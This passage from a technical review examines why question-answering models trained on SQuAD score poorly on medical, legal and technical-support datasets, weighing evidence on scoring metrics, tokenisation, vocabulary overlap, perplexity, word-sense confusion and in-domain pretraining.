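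Nguyen and colleagues found similar cases in COVID-QA. In one, the question is where a viral protein goes, and the reference answer is "the Golgi". Given the shortened article, RoBERTa returned that phrase and the rest of the sentence, which describes the protein's route. The answer is correct, but its F1 is only about 0.13 because, after "the" is removed, the reference has one word and the prediction has 15.

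EM and F1 behave differently as answers get longer. If a model misses the first two words of a 48-word answer, EM is zero but F1 is 0.98. EM is therefore nearly useless for long answers, as on TechQA. F1 is low, however, when the model gives only a short part of a long reference answer, such as "thirty days" for a whole notice clause. That low score may be unfair if the reader is a manager who needs only the notice period, but not if the reader is a lawyer who needs the whole clause. Liu and colleagues count a prediction as correct only if it covers the whole marked clause, which suits the lawyer.

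Reference answers can also be incomplete. *Extracting Norms from Contracts Via ChatGPT* (2024) reports that, in a manual check of some CUAD contracts, annotations on termination often left out relevant passages. A model that marks one of those passages gets no credit for it.

The strongest evidence against EM and F1 comes from general questions. Ho, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale*, compared automatic scores with human judgements of 1,288 answers from eight prompted models. The correlation was 0.22 for EM and 0.40 for F1, while the best of three language models acting as judges reached 0.85. The problem is probably smaller for encoder models, which cannot add their own words around a correct answer as prompted models can. Most of the reference answers were names, places and numbers, so the study provides little evidence about answers that are whole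 clauses. *ListQA* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.965 between human F1 and F1 from a language-model judge on answers in list form, but its questions test recall of facts without a document.

A better scoring method would raise the specialist results, but not enough to close the gap. Two TechQA annotators agreed at an F1 of 76.3, while RoBERTa scored 5.9 under nearly equally strict scoring.

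## Measurements of vocabulary and of the distance between datasets

RoBERTa's short answers do not explain its score on TechQA, where it must often have selected the wrong part of the text. Unfamiliar words could be the reason, since a model that cannot interpret a passage can do little except look for words that also appear in the question. Some researchers have tested this by changing how models split specialist words. Others have measured the distance between specialist and general text and compared it with the models' scores.

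### How a model handles a word outside its vocabulary

An encoder model has a fixed vocabulary, about 30,000 tokens for BERT and 50,000 for RoBERTa. To build it, a program starts from single characters and keeps joining pieces that often occur together in a large body of text, until the vocabulary reaches the chosen size. Common words end up as single tokens, and rarer words take several. BERT's vocabulary comes from Wikipedia and books, so it has "insulin" and "diabetes" but not "naloxone", a drug that reverses opioid overdoses.

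*Domain-Specific Language Model Pretraining for Biomedical Natural Language Processing* (Gu, Tinn and colleagues, 2020) compared BERT's vocabulary with those of SciBERT, which was trained on scientific papers, and the paper's own PubMedBERT, which was trained only on PubMed abstracts.

| Term | BERT | SciBERT | PubMedBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| hypertension | hyper-tension | whole | whole |
| nephropathy | ne-ph-rop-athy | whole | whole |
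| naloxone | na-lo-xon-e | nal-oxo-ne | whole |
| acetyltransferase | ace-ty-lt-ran-sf-eras-e | acetyl-transferase | whole |

An acetyltransferase is an enzyme that transfers acetyl groups. SciBERT splits the word into two pieces that preserve this meaning, while BERT splits it into seven pieces unrelated to the meaning, including "ran" and "eras".

Specialist words could reduce accuracy in several ways. If a word was rare in the training text, the model has had little chance to learn its meaning, however the word is split. Splitting it into meaningless pieces adds to the difficulty, because the model must infer the word's meaning from their combination, and it also makes the input longer. In Gu and colleagues' tests, the average BioASQ input was 702 tokens with the general vocabulary and 541 with the PubMed vocabulary. A long article would therefore need about 30% more windows with the general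 vocabulary, and each extra window adds a candidate answer that could be wrong.

A model can sometimes find the answer span despite an unfamiliar name. If the question and the article both contain "naloxone", the model can match the same four subword pieces in each without having learned what the drug does. It needs to have learned this if the question asks about an "opioid antagonist" and the article only names the drug. Unfamiliar words should therefore cause less trouble in COVID-QA, whose question writers could see the answer and reuse its wording, than in TechQA.

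Larger vocabularies reduce the splitting of words into pieces but do not eliminate it. Balde, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of LLMs in Medical Text Summarization*, counted the pieces per word in news articles and PubMed abstracts. Llama-2, with a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, used 1.23 pieces per word for news and 1.45 for the abstracts. Llama-3.1, with 128,000 tokens, used 1.07 and 1.21.

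### Whether the splitting itself lowers accuracy

Balde and colleagues found that language models wrote worse summaries of medical texts with a high concentration of split words, and that adding medical words to the vocabulary helped. The first result is weak evidence about splitting, because texts full of split words also tend to be the most technical, but the second is more direct. *Specialised or Generic?* (2025), a comparison of radiology language models, found that a vocabulary built from radiology text generally gave the best results. Pretraining narrowed the difference, however, and in some cases models with a general or broader medical vocabulary came close to those with the radiology one.

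Gu and colleagues' experiments help separate the effect of a model's vocabulary from the effect of its training text. The scores below are averages over 13 biomedical tasks, which include yes/no questions but no span selection.

| Pretraining text | Vocabulary | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| General only (BERT with capital letters) | General | 75.9 |
| General, then PubMed | General | 80.3 |
| General, then PubMed | PubMed | 80.0 |
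| PubMed only | PubMed | 81.2 |

Training on PubMed abstracts added more than four points even though the model kept BERT's vocabulary. Replacing the vocabulary as well added nothing. Gu and colleagues credit the PubMed vocabulary with a significant gain, but in their comparison the model with the general vocabulary had also started from general text, so both the vocabulary and the starting point differed.

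Jiménez Gutiérrez, Sun and Su (2023), in *Biomedical Language Models are Robust to Sub-optimal Tokenization*, tested the quality of the splits more directly. They first measured how well the pieces matched the meaningful parts of biomedical words, such as "nephr" (kidney) and "ectomy" (surgical removal). On a scale of 0 to 100, BERT's vocabulary scored 16.2, PubMedBERT's 19.2 and their own new vocabulary 48.5. They then pretrained two models on the same biomedical text of about 4 billion words, one with PubMedBERT's vocabulary and one with the new one. On five tests of finding the names of diseases, chemicals and genes, the two models' scores differed by at most 0.7 points. With only 500 training examples, the new vocabulary's largest gain was 2.0 points, on gene names.

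A model's later layers can recover the meaning of a word that was split poorly. PubMedBERT splits "epicarditis", an inflammation of the tissue around the heart, into "epic-ardi-tis". When Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues averaged the vectors for these pieces, the nearest words included "epicardiectomy", an operation whose name shares two of them. In the model's final output, the nearest words included "perimyocarditis", which is close in meaning but shares only the piece "tis".

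Adding specialist words to existing general models has had mixed results. *AVocaDo* (2021) describes a method that can turn "red-uc-tase" into the single token "reductase". On a test of classifying relations between chemicals and proteins, the method raised RoBERTa's score by 0.9 points and lowered that of ELECTRA, another encoder model, by the same amount. *Don't Stop Pretraining* (Gururangan, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) reports that RoBERTa's score on this test has a standard deviation of 1.0 between training runs, so the gain could be due to chance.

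In law, the evidence comes from a Chinese text-generating model. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Gold Panning in Vocabulary*, scored its answers to legal questions with BLEU, which measures how many word sequences they share with reference answers. Training on legal questions raised the score from 10.3 to 26.7. Adding an expert-written legal vocabulary gave 26.2, and adding words chosen for their influence on the model during training gave 28.6. The choice of words affected the score much less than the training examples did.

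Most of these experiments used models already trained on specialist text, so they do not show that poor splits are harmless to a model trained only on general text and SQuAD. Such a model has had much less opportunity to learn that "na-lo-xon-e" is a drug. The results do suggest that lack of exposure to specialist text is a bigger problem than the splits, and that training on such text helps more than a new vocabulary. None of the experiments measures how the splits affect the choice of an answer span.

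### Capital letters and whole-word masking

How a model handles names and long words also depends on whether it keeps capital letters and whether pretraining hides whole words or single pieces of them. The table compares the F1 scores that Sengupta and colleagues got from BERT-large after SQuAD training.

| Test set | Piece masking, capitals kept | Whole-word masking, capitals kept | Whole-word masking, capitals removed |
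|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 91.1 | 92.9 | 92.8 |
| DuoRC | 67.5 | 70.5 | 71.5 |
| COVID-QA | 40.3 | 37.7 | 38.6 |
| TechQA | 7.1 | 7.6 | 9.0 |
| CUAD | 4.8 | 1.7 | 4.1 |

With whole-word masking, keeping capitals lowers the score slightly on every dataset except SQuAD. With piece masking, keeping capitals raises the CUAD score from 3.6 to 4.8. Capitals therefore have no consistent effect. Gu and colleagues also found that biomedical models with and without capitals performed about equally well.

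Sengupta and colleagues recommend whole-word masking for new fields, but their only clear gain outside SQuAD is on film plots. Gu and colleagues found a broader benefit, with whole-word masking raising PubMedBERT's average score from 79.6 to 81.2. The difference may come from the words hidden during training, which were medical terms for PubMedBERT but mostly the vocabulary of Wikipedia and books for BERT.

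### How much vocabulary general and specialist texts share

Vocabulary overlap is a simple measure of distance. *SciBERT* (2019) reports that BERT's vocabulary and a scientific one of the same size have 42% of their tokens in common. *A Survey of Pre-trained Language Models for Processing Scientific Text* (2024) gives a lower figure, 0.28, because it uses the Jaccard index, which divides the number of shared tokens by the number of distinct tokens in the two vocabularies combined. If two vocabularies of equal size share a fraction s of their tokens, the index is s / (2 − s), so 42% corresponds to about 0.27. The index is 0.25 for BERT and PubMedBERT, and 0.49 for SciBERT and PubMedBERT.

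Gururangan and colleagues compared the 10,000 most frequent words in several kinds of text, leaving out words such as "the". News and Amazon reviews shared many of these words with the kind of text on which RoBERTa was pretrained, while biomedical and computer science papers shared far fewer. Legal text may be closer to everyday language. *Domain Adversarial Fine-Tuning as an Effective Regularizer* (2020) reports a 36.6% overlap between legal text and news, and describes most other pairs of fields as dissimilar.

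These figures do not match the losses in accuracy. Models lose far more accuracy on contracts than on biomedical text, and their loss on Amazon reviews is about the same as BERT-large's loss on BioASQ. Overlap measures only whether two texts use the same words, so it misses differences in meaning, as with "party", which is common in both contracts and news but means something different in each.

Language also varies within specialist fields. *Exploring subdomain variation in biomedical language* (Lippincott, Ó Séaghdha and Korhonen, 2011) compared 38 subfields of biomedicine using articles from 342 journals. It measured vocabulary, grammar, topics, sentence length and pronoun use, and found that clinical and laboratory subjects formed separate clusters. Genetics and molecular biology, the usual sources of data for biomedical language tools, were not representative of the other subfields.

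Such differences seem to affect models too. In tests by Gu and colleagues, pretraining on PubMed text raised BERT's average on their biomedical tasks from 75.9 to 80.3, but further pretraining on hospital notes lowered it to 77.3. A model's score on COVID-QA, which consists of research articles, is therefore a poor guide to how it would do on patients' records.

### Similarity scores for whole datasets

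Sengupta and colleagues also tried to explain the SQuAD-trained models' scores by measuring how similar each dataset is to SQuAD. The force-directed measure takes its name from a method of drawing graphs in which related items pull each other closer. It defines the similarity of a training set i and a test set j as

similarity = 2Pᵢⱼ / Pⱼ

where Pᵢⱼ is the F1 of a model trained on i and tested on j, and Pⱼ is the F1 of a model trained and tested on j. The formula therefore contains the transfer score that it is supposed to explain. If long documents lower a SQuAD-trained model's F1 on contracts, the similarity of SQuAD and CUAD falls too, whatever the real cause.

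The measure can still be useful as a description, because dividing by Pⱼ adjusts for tests that are hard even with the right training. In Sen and Saffari's results, the SQuAD-trained model scored 41.1 on NewsQA and 20.2 on QuAC, but the similarities are much closer, at 1.37 and 1.21. Sengupta and colleagues, however, give no scores for models trained on the specialist datasets, so it is unclear how much the denominator affects their ranking. They rank the datasets DuoRC, COVID-QA, TechQA, CUAD and say that BERT's F1 scores follow the same order, but in their main results BERT does better on CUAD than on TechQA.

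Their other measures do not use F1. The first row below gives BERT's F1 for comparison, and the other rows give similarity to SQuAD.

| | DuoRC | COVID-QA | CUAD | TechQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT's F1 | 69.3 | 42.1 | 15.0 | 9.2 |
| Common-word correlation | −0.67 | −0.23 | −0.50 | −0.27 |
| TEXT embedding | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| TASK embedding, average | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| TASK embedding, layer 11 | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.69 |
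| TASK embedding, layer 12 | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |

The common-word correlation compares how two datasets rank 100 common words by frequency. It runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. All four values are negative, and DuoRC has the lowest although models transfer to it best. But Sengupta and colleagues list DuoRC as the most similar, apparently because they ignored the minus signs. Negative values are surprising for texts in the same language. They may arise because some of the 100 words are frequent in only one of the two datasets, which lowers the correlation.

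For the TEXT embedding, Sengupta and colleagues ran each dataset through BERT without further training and averaged the output into a single vector. They measured each dataset's distance to SQuAD by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way. Ranking the four datasets by similarity gives the same order as ranking them by BERT's scores. But four datasets have only 24 possible orders, so the match could be chance, and ranking them by document length gives the same order. The sizes of the differences also fit poorly, since DuoRC and COVID-QA differ by only 0.02 in similarity but by 27 points in BERT's F1.

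The TASK embedding records which of the model's weights matter most for a dataset's questions and answers. Because it reflects the answers as well as the text, a low similarity between two datasets could come from long answers as easily as from specialist language. The embedding can be calculated separately for each layer, and Sengupta and colleagues infer that, in the last two layers, specialist text overwhelms what the model has learned about answering questions.

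The results for individual layers do not support this. In layer 11, TechQA has a similarity of 0.69, about the same as in earlier layers, yet BERT scores lower on TechQA than on any other dataset. The similarity for COVID-QA drops to 0.37, although BERT does far better on it than on TechQA. In layer 12, the similarity is below 0.00000001 for every dataset, including DuoRC, so it cannot explain why some datasets are harder than others. Values that small for all four datasets look more like a numerical artefact than a real difference between fields, perhaps because the method found almost no signal in that layer.

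### How surprised a model is by the text

Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts a text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σᵢ log pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the probability the model gives the i-th of n tokens. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4. Sengupta and colleagues calculated the perplexity of four models on the contexts and questions of all five datasets, including SQuAD, and correlated it with F1. They expected higher perplexity to go with lower scores.

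| Model | Type | Correlation with F1 | Share of variation in F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Encoder, SQuAD-trained | −0.17 | 3% |
| RoBERTa | Encoder, SQuAD-trained | −0.48 | 23% |
| Falcon | Prompted | −0.77 | 59% |
| Platypus | Prompted | −0.90 | 81% |

All four correlations have the expected sign, but each is calculated from only five points. With so few, a correlation must be stronger than about −0.88 to be significant at the 5% level, and only the one for Platypus is. The correlations are also weakest for the encoder models, whose loss of accuracy they would need to explain. Perplexity does not depend on the answers, so it could not reveal a difference in annotation rules even with many more datasets.

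Gururangan and colleagues' measurements give another reason to doubt that unfamiliar text explains most of the drop in accuracy. They report RoBERTa's average loss in predicting hidden tokens, and raising e to the power of that loss gives the perplexity. The perplexity is 3.3 on text like RoBERTa's pretraining data, 3.7 on biomedical papers and 8.2 on Amazon reviews. RoBERTa predicts biomedical papers almost as well as familiar text, but after training on SQuAD it loses 50 F1 points on COVID-QA. Miller and colleagues' models lost only 17 points on Amazon reviews, which are much less predictable.

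The biomedical figure may be too favourable, because the average includes many ordinary words and because a model can often guess a hidden piece of a split term from the visible pieces. A fairer test would hide only whole medical terms and measure how well RoBERTa predicts them.

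## Tests of whether models separate specialist from everyday word senses

Everyday words such as "cell", "host", "notice" and "party" can have a particular meaning in medicine or law. Sengupta and colleagues proposed that models trained on general text confuse the specialist and everyday meanings, and that this contributes to their low scores on specialist questions.

The idea is plausible, but not knowing a word's specialist sense should matter more for some questions than for others. As with "naloxone", a model can match a repeated word without having learned what it means. If an article calls bats the "natural host" of a virus, only a question worded differently, such as "Which animals carry the virus?", requires the model to know that a host can be an infected organism.

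### Comparing a word's vectors across sentences

For each of DuoRC, COVID-QA, CUAD and TechQA, Sengupta and colleagues listed the words in the training documents by frequency, dropped stop words, numbers and any word missing from the models' vocabularies, and randomly picked five relevant words with more than one meaning to test. The datasets usually contained only one sense of each word, so the researchers took examples of the other senses from vocabulary.com. They collected ten contexts for each sense.

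They then ran every context through each model without further training, extracted the vector for the target word, and averaged the cosine similarities between pairs of vectors. Ten contexts per sense give 45 pairs within a sense and 100 pairs between two senses. If a model separates the senses, vectors from the same sense should be much more similar than vectors from different senses.

The table shows the results for "server", which means a computer in TechQA and a waiter in everyday use. The gap is the average of the two within-sense figures minus the between-sense figure. SenseBERT is a version of BERT whose pretraining included predicting word senses. The last four models are text generators.

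| Model | Computer | Waiter | Between senses | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| RoBERTa | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.06 |
| SciBERT | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.10 |
| SenseBERT | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.14 |
| Falcon | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| Platypus | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| Gemma | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.03 |
| Mistral | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.26 | 0.20 |

Falcon's similarity scores were 0.97 or higher for every word and sense, which Sengupta and colleagues took as a sign that the model fails to recognise differences in usage. They judged RoBERTa somewhat better and BERT strong, and recommended starting with BERT for linguistically difficult datasets.

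### Different senses from different sources

The specialist contexts came from journal articles, contracts and support documents, while the everyday ones came from a dictionary website. A difference between the two groups of vectors could therefore reflect the style and subject of the surrounding text instead of the word's meaning.

Surrounding text has a large effect on these vectors. In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, Ethayarajh (2019) measured how much a word's vector varies from sentence to sentence in BERT, GPT-2 and an older model, ELMo. Words such as "the", "of" and "to" were among those that varied most, even though they have few senses. Ethayarajh concluded that the variation is driven by the variety of contexts a word appears in, rather than by how many meanings it has.

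A simple control would be to compare BERT's vectors for a word with only one meaning, such as "Tuesday", in support documents and in dictionary examples. If these also differed, part of the gap for "server" would come from the source of the sentences, not the meaning of the word.

Some of the results are also hard to explain if the gap measures only knowledge of word senses. For "host", BERT has within-sense similarities of 0.81 and 0.61, which average 0.71, and a between-sense similarity of 0.42, so its gap is 0.29. BioBERT was pretrained on biomedical text, but its within-sense similarities are 0.87 and 0.84 and its between-sense similarity is 0.76, a gap of only 0.10. SenseBERT's gap is smaller than BERT's for both "host" and "server", even though its pretraining targeted word senses. The gap probably measures something else as well, though it is possible that specialist pretraining and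 sense training both made models worse at separating senses.

### Why the models' cosines are not comparable

Cosine similarity depends on how a model's vectors are spread out as well as on what the words mean. If all of a model's vectors point in roughly the same direction, any two words will look similar. Ethayarajh gives the example of a word whose vectors have an average similarity of 0.95 across contexts, in a model where two random words average 0.99. The word's vectors differ from one another more than those of unrelated words do, so the 0.95 doesn't show that context has little effect.

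Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, measured the average cosine similarity between random tokens in Wikipedia text. In the two layers of each model where it was highest, it was 0.40 and 0.51 for BERT, and 0.71 and 0.75 for RoBERTa. A high cosine similarity between two uses of a word in RoBERTa is therefore partly a property of the model, not just a sign that the uses have similar meanings.

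The baseline limits how large the gap between senses can be, although subtracting it from every figure would not change the gap. With a baseline of 0.75, RoBERTa's similarities can range only from 0.75 for random words to 1 for identical vectors. Its gap of 0.06 for "server" is about a fifth of that range. BERT's gap of 0.31 is about three fifths of its range if its baseline is 0.51. For "Windows", the operating system or the glass kind, the gap is 57% of the range for RoBERTa and 83% for BERT. RoBERTa still separates the senses less than BERT does, but the difference is much smaller than the raw figures suggest.

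Sengupta and colleagues did not measure the average similarity between random words in Falcon. If it were 0.96, the gap between the between-sense similarity of 0.97 and the within-sense similarity of 0.98 would be a quarter of the range from that baseline to 1. The published figures are rounded to two decimal places, so the true gap could be anywhere from zero to about twice as large.

Timkey and van Schijndel also found that a few of the 768 numbers in each vector largely determine the cosine. A small example shows how this happens. Take the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1). Their cosine is

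(10 × 10 + 1 × (−1)) / (√101 × √101) = 99 / 101 = 0.98

even though they point in opposite directions on the second number. If every word in the model has a value near 10 on the first number, that number carries no information about meaning. Subtracting its average leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), whose cosine is −1.

In RoBERTa's final layer, three of the 768 numbers in each token's vector account for about 95% of the average cosine similarity between random tokens. BERT has the same problem. When Timkey and van Schijndel removed a single number from the vectors in its eleventh layer, the new cosine similarities explained less than 5% of the variation in the original ones. Depending on the layer, BERT's wide gaps may therefore be no more reliable than RoBERTa's narrow ones.

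These dominant numbers often have little effect on a model's output. Timkey and van Schijndel set each number in turn to zero and measured how far the model's word predictions changed. In GPT-2 and XLNet, removing the numbers that dominate the cosine had almost no effect. In BERT, the mismatch between a number's influence on the cosine and its influence on predictions was smaller. Subtracting each number's average and dividing by its standard deviation brought the similarities closer to human judgements of word similarity in nearly every layer. Sengupta and colleagues could rerun their test with this correction without training anything.

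### Tokenisation as an explanation

Sengupta and colleagues attribute the high similarities of RoBERTa and Falcon to how both models split text into subword tokens. Both use byte-level byte-pair encoding, which builds tokens from individual bytes, while Platypus, Mistral and Gemma use the SentencePiece tokenizer. In an earlier abstract, they considered another explanation for RoBERTa's figures, that its vectors are densely packed together. This explanation fits the baseline measurements better.

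Gemma is a counterexample in the researchers' own results, because it uses SentencePiece, yet its gaps for "server", "Java" and "Windows" are 0.03, 0.03 and 0.06, compared with 0.06, 0.09 and 0.15 for RoBERTa. XLNet also uses SentencePiece, and Timkey and van Schijndel found that random tokens in one of its layers have an average similarity of 0.98. The test also included only words in the models' vocabularies, so it is a poor test of the effects of splitting specialist terms.

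### Sense separation and question-answering scores

If confusing specialist and everyday word senses explains the low scores, models should do worse on datasets where they separate those senses poorly. BERT's results do not fit this prediction. The table covers 12 of the 20 words and gives BERT's F1 on each dataset after training on SQuAD.

| Dataset | BERT's F1 | Gap between senses for each word |
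|---|---|---|
| DuoRC | 69.3 | film 0.19, couple 0.25, past 0.18 |
| COVID-QA | 42.1 | treatment 0.27, host 0.29 |
| CUAD | 15.0 | party 0.34, company 0.30, notice 0.32 |
| TechQA | 9.2 | server 0.31, Java 0.28, Windows 0.41, following 0.29 |

The gaps between senses are smallest for film plots, on which BERT does best. The noun "film" and the verb "film" are close in meaning, unlike the two kinds of "Java", so this pattern does not prove that separating senses is harmful or irrelevant. But BERT scores very low on contracts and support documents even though its vectors for "party" and "server" differ clearly between senses.

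Comparisons between models show no clearer link between sense separation and accuracy. Sengupta and colleagues say that better sense separation helps to explain why Platypus outperforms Falcon on average. In their zero-shot tests of prompted models, Platypus scored higher on SQuAD, DuoRC and COVID-QA. But Falcon scored higher on two of the three specialist sets, CUAD (8.6 F1 to 5.6) and TechQA (9.3 to 6.9), even though its gaps on the words from those two sets were near zero.

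None of these results links confusion between a word's senses to wrong answers. Sengupta and colleagues extracted vectors from sentences they had collected, and did not check whether the models did worse on questions containing the same words. They also acknowledge that their sample of twenty words, with ten contexts per sense, is small. The results are enough to raise the hypothesis that confusing word senses explains lost accuracy, but they are very weak evidence for it.

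### Asking models what a word means

Researchers can test this more directly by asking a model to choose or write the meaning of a word in a sentence, a task called word-sense disambiguation. In a 2025 study by Meconi and colleagues, leading language models matched systems built for the task and carried over better to new fields, according to *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation* (2026). *Inspicio* (2026) describes the same study more cautiously, reporting that the best models approached the specialised systems but trailed expert annotators. Both reviews mention that models still have difficulty with rare senses. The specialist meaning of an everyday word is often rare in general text, so some of these errors could be the kind the hypothesis predicts.

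*Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (Keng and Sun, 2026) uses medical terms to compare Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small general-purpose text generator, with UltraMedical, a version of the same model with further training on medical data. If medical training teaches the clinical senses of words, UltraMedical should do better.

The terms came from README, a dataset of sentences from patients' records in which medical experts had marked terms that someone with no more than a seventh-grade education would find hard. Keng and Sun used a text-similarity model to compare each term's medical definition with its non-technical definitions in Wiktionary. They counted a term as jargon if its medical definition was very different from all the non-technical ones, and as non-jargon otherwise. This gave 5,977 jargon and 2,095 non-jargon entries.

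In one task, the model had to choose the right definition of a term in a sentence from five options. In the other, it had to judge whether the term was jargon in that sentence, meaning specialised terminology that a layperson would probably not understand. The table shows accuracy in per cent, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Task | Test items | Chance | General model | UltraMedical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
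| Choose the definition | 1,495 | 20 | 76.1 (73.8 to 78.2) | 74.1 (71.8 to 76.3) |
| Identify jargon | 2,990 | 50 | 58.8 (57.0 to 60.6) | 53.1 (51.3 to 54.9) |

The general model scored higher on both tasks, even when Keng and Sun reworded the questions, reversed the order of the options or removed the instruction to act as a clinical assistant. On definitions, though, the models' intervals overlap and the lead shrank to 0.3 points without that instruction, so the safest conclusion is that medical training did not help. On identifying jargon, the general model's lead is statistically significant, but both models scored close to chance.

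The two models made opposite errors on the jargon task. Only UltraMedical was wrong on 368 items, and in 367 of them it labelled an ordinary term, such as "elevated" or "vaccination", as jargon. Only the general model was wrong on 197 items, and in 196 of them it missed a term that counted as jargon. UltraMedical was also overconfident. When it assigned high probabilities to its answers, its accuracy was well below them.

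The general model's misses are the closest evidence for the hypothesis. It labelled "dressings" as ordinary in a sentence about surgical staples and drains, and "compression" as ordinary in a sentence about treatment for vein disease. Keng and Sun infer that it used the everyday meanings, such as salad dressing. But the model was asked whether a layperson would understand the term, and most people know what a wound dressing is, so it could have had the correct sense and still labelled the word ordinary.

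UltraMedical's errors are also ambiguous, because every item in the non-jargon set came from terms that README's experts had marked as hard for lay readers. Keng and Sun reclassified these terms because their medical and everyday definitions were similar. So when UltraMedical labelled "vaccination" as jargon, it agreed with the experts' original marking. Its accuracy of 53.1% may reflect the definition of jargon as much as its grasp of medical language.

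The definition task avoids this problem but does not test confusion with everyday senses. The four wrong options were the medical definitions most similar to the right one. For "aorta", they all describe other blood vessels. A model that took "dressings" to mean salad dressing would not find that meaning among the options, and could still pick the right one by elimination. The test also mixes ambiguous everyday words with rare terms such as "hydromyelia", which have no everyday meaning, and the scores combine both groups.

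Keng and Sun also examined where the difference between the models arises. The score for each possible answer is a sum of contributions from 1,056 internal components, so they could measure how accurate each component would be on its own. On definitions, the four best components were the same in both models, and UltraMedical differed mainly by giving more weight to components that favour the answer "jargon". Learning new weights from 1,200 training examples raised UltraMedical's accuracy at identifying jargon from 53.1% to 56.1%. This suggests that medical training changed the model's bias more than its knowledge of terms, although the method misses any effect that one component has through another.

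The study covers only one pair of models. Keng and Sun could not isolate the effect of medical data because UltraMedical's training procedure also differed. They tried to train a controlled version, but the results were not reliable enough to use. Neither task involves marking a span of text, so the study cannot show how much word sense contributes to the errors of SQuAD-trained models.

### Replacing the ambiguous words

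Researchers could test directly whether a model confuses word senses by changing only the ambiguous words. They could take COVID-QA or CUAD questions whose answer depends on such a word and replace it with an equivalent that has only one likely meaning, such as "infected organism" for "host" or "signatory" for "party". They would then run the same SQuAD-trained model on both versions. If the model had confused the senses, its F1 should be higher on the reworded questions.

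The replacement for the ambiguous word would have to appear wherever the original did in both the question and the document, so that word overlap stayed the same. A control group of questions would have an unambiguous word replaced in the same way, because any edit can change a model's answer. Yue and colleagues made similar substitutions in emrQA, but these made the questions harder instead of removing ambiguity.

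Such a test should include standardised similarities for the same words. If sense confusion causes errors, replacing words should help most where the model separates their senses least. The results would also show whether the similarities predict question-answering performance.

Confused word senses can lower accuracy only on questions that depend on an ambiguous word, so the share of such questions limits how much of the loss they can explain. Suppose one in ten COVID-QA questions depends on such a word, and RoBERTa scores zero on all of them but would otherwise score 90. Confused senses would then account for 9 of the 50 F1 points it loses. To account for half of the loss, at least 28% of the questions would have to depend on such words, even if the model got every one of them wrong.

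## Experiments that add unlabelled specialist text or generated questions

Replacing individual words would test one part of the idea that specialist language causes the loss. A broader test is to train the model on a large amount of medical or legal text before training it on SQuAD, with everything else unchanged. This text contains no marked answers, so under the theory of dataset shift, a large gain in accuracy would mean that unfamiliar language caused much of the loss.

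A small gain is harder to interpret, because language might not be the main problem, or the extra training might have used the wrong kind of text or erased some of what the model had learned from Wikipedia. Many published experiments also train the model on labelled specialist questions afterwards, so they measure what the text adds to labelled training rather than how much of the zero-shot gap it closes.

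### In-domain pretraining step by step

Training on unlabelled specialist text continues an encoder model's original pretraining. Researchers start from the weights of a general model such as RoBERTa and cut the specialist documents into pieces that fit its input. They hide a random sample of the tokens, usually 15%, and the model predicts the token in each gap. The loss for a gap is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct token. In "Naloxone reverses the effects of ____", a general model might give "opioids" a probability of 0.05, for a loss of 3.0. If training on medical text raises the probability to 0.6, the loss falls to 0.51. Training adjusts all the model's weights to reduce the average loss, usually over several passes through the text.

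The researchers then replace the part of the model that predicts hidden tokens with the start and end vectors, S and E, and train the model on SQuAD in the usual way. The amount of specialist text varies widely. Gangi Reddy, Iyer and colleagues (2020), in *End-to-End QA on COVID-19*, made eight passes through 225 million tokens of coronavirus research. Training one version of BioBERT on 4.5 billion words of PubMed abstracts took 23 days on eight graphics processors.

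Gururangan and colleagues found that further pretraining RoBERTa on unlabelled text from a new field, which they call domain-adaptive pretraining, consistently improved its performance on tasks from that field. Those tasks involved classifying texts, so the result may not hold for finding an answer span in a passage.

### The same SQuAD training with and without specialist text

Pan, Sheng and colleagues (2022) ran the most direct test in *Task Transfer and Domain Adaptation for Zero-Shot Question Answering*. They compared four versions of RoBERTa-base, all trained last on SQuAD and none trained on questions from the test sets. The first was trained on SQuAD alone. Before SQuAD, the second was pretrained on unlabelled text from the field being tested, and the third was trained on labelled text from that field to recognise entities, which means marking names such as diseases or film titles.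 The fourth had both kinds of extra training.

The test questions cover films, news, biomedicine and COVID-19. The film and biomedical questions come from MS MARCO, a collection of questions that people typed into a search engine. The news questions come from NewsQA, and the COVID-19 questions come from COVID-QA. The table gives the models' F1 scores.

| Training before SQuAD | Films | News | Biomedicine | COVID-QA |
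|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.1 | 57.0 | 58.0 | 42.0 |
| Unlabelled text | 60.7 | 54.4 | 57.8 | 47.2 |
| Entity recognition | 68.0 | 56.0 | 58.9 | 42.7 |
| Unlabelled text, then entity recognition | 66.4 | 54.2 | 55.1 | 43.1 |

Unlabelled text helped only on COVID-QA, where it added 5.2 points. It made no real difference in biomedicine and lowered the score on films by 6.4 points. Pan and colleagues suggest that the extra pretraining overwrote useful knowledge, since RoBERTa had already been trained on Wikipedia, the source of SQuAD's passages.

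How closely the training text matches the test also seems to matter. The COVID-19 text came from the same collection of articles as COVID-QA, so the model may have trained on some of the test articles. The biomedical model had trained on research papers, but its test questions were searches such as "what sugar is found in rna", which web pages answer in everyday language.

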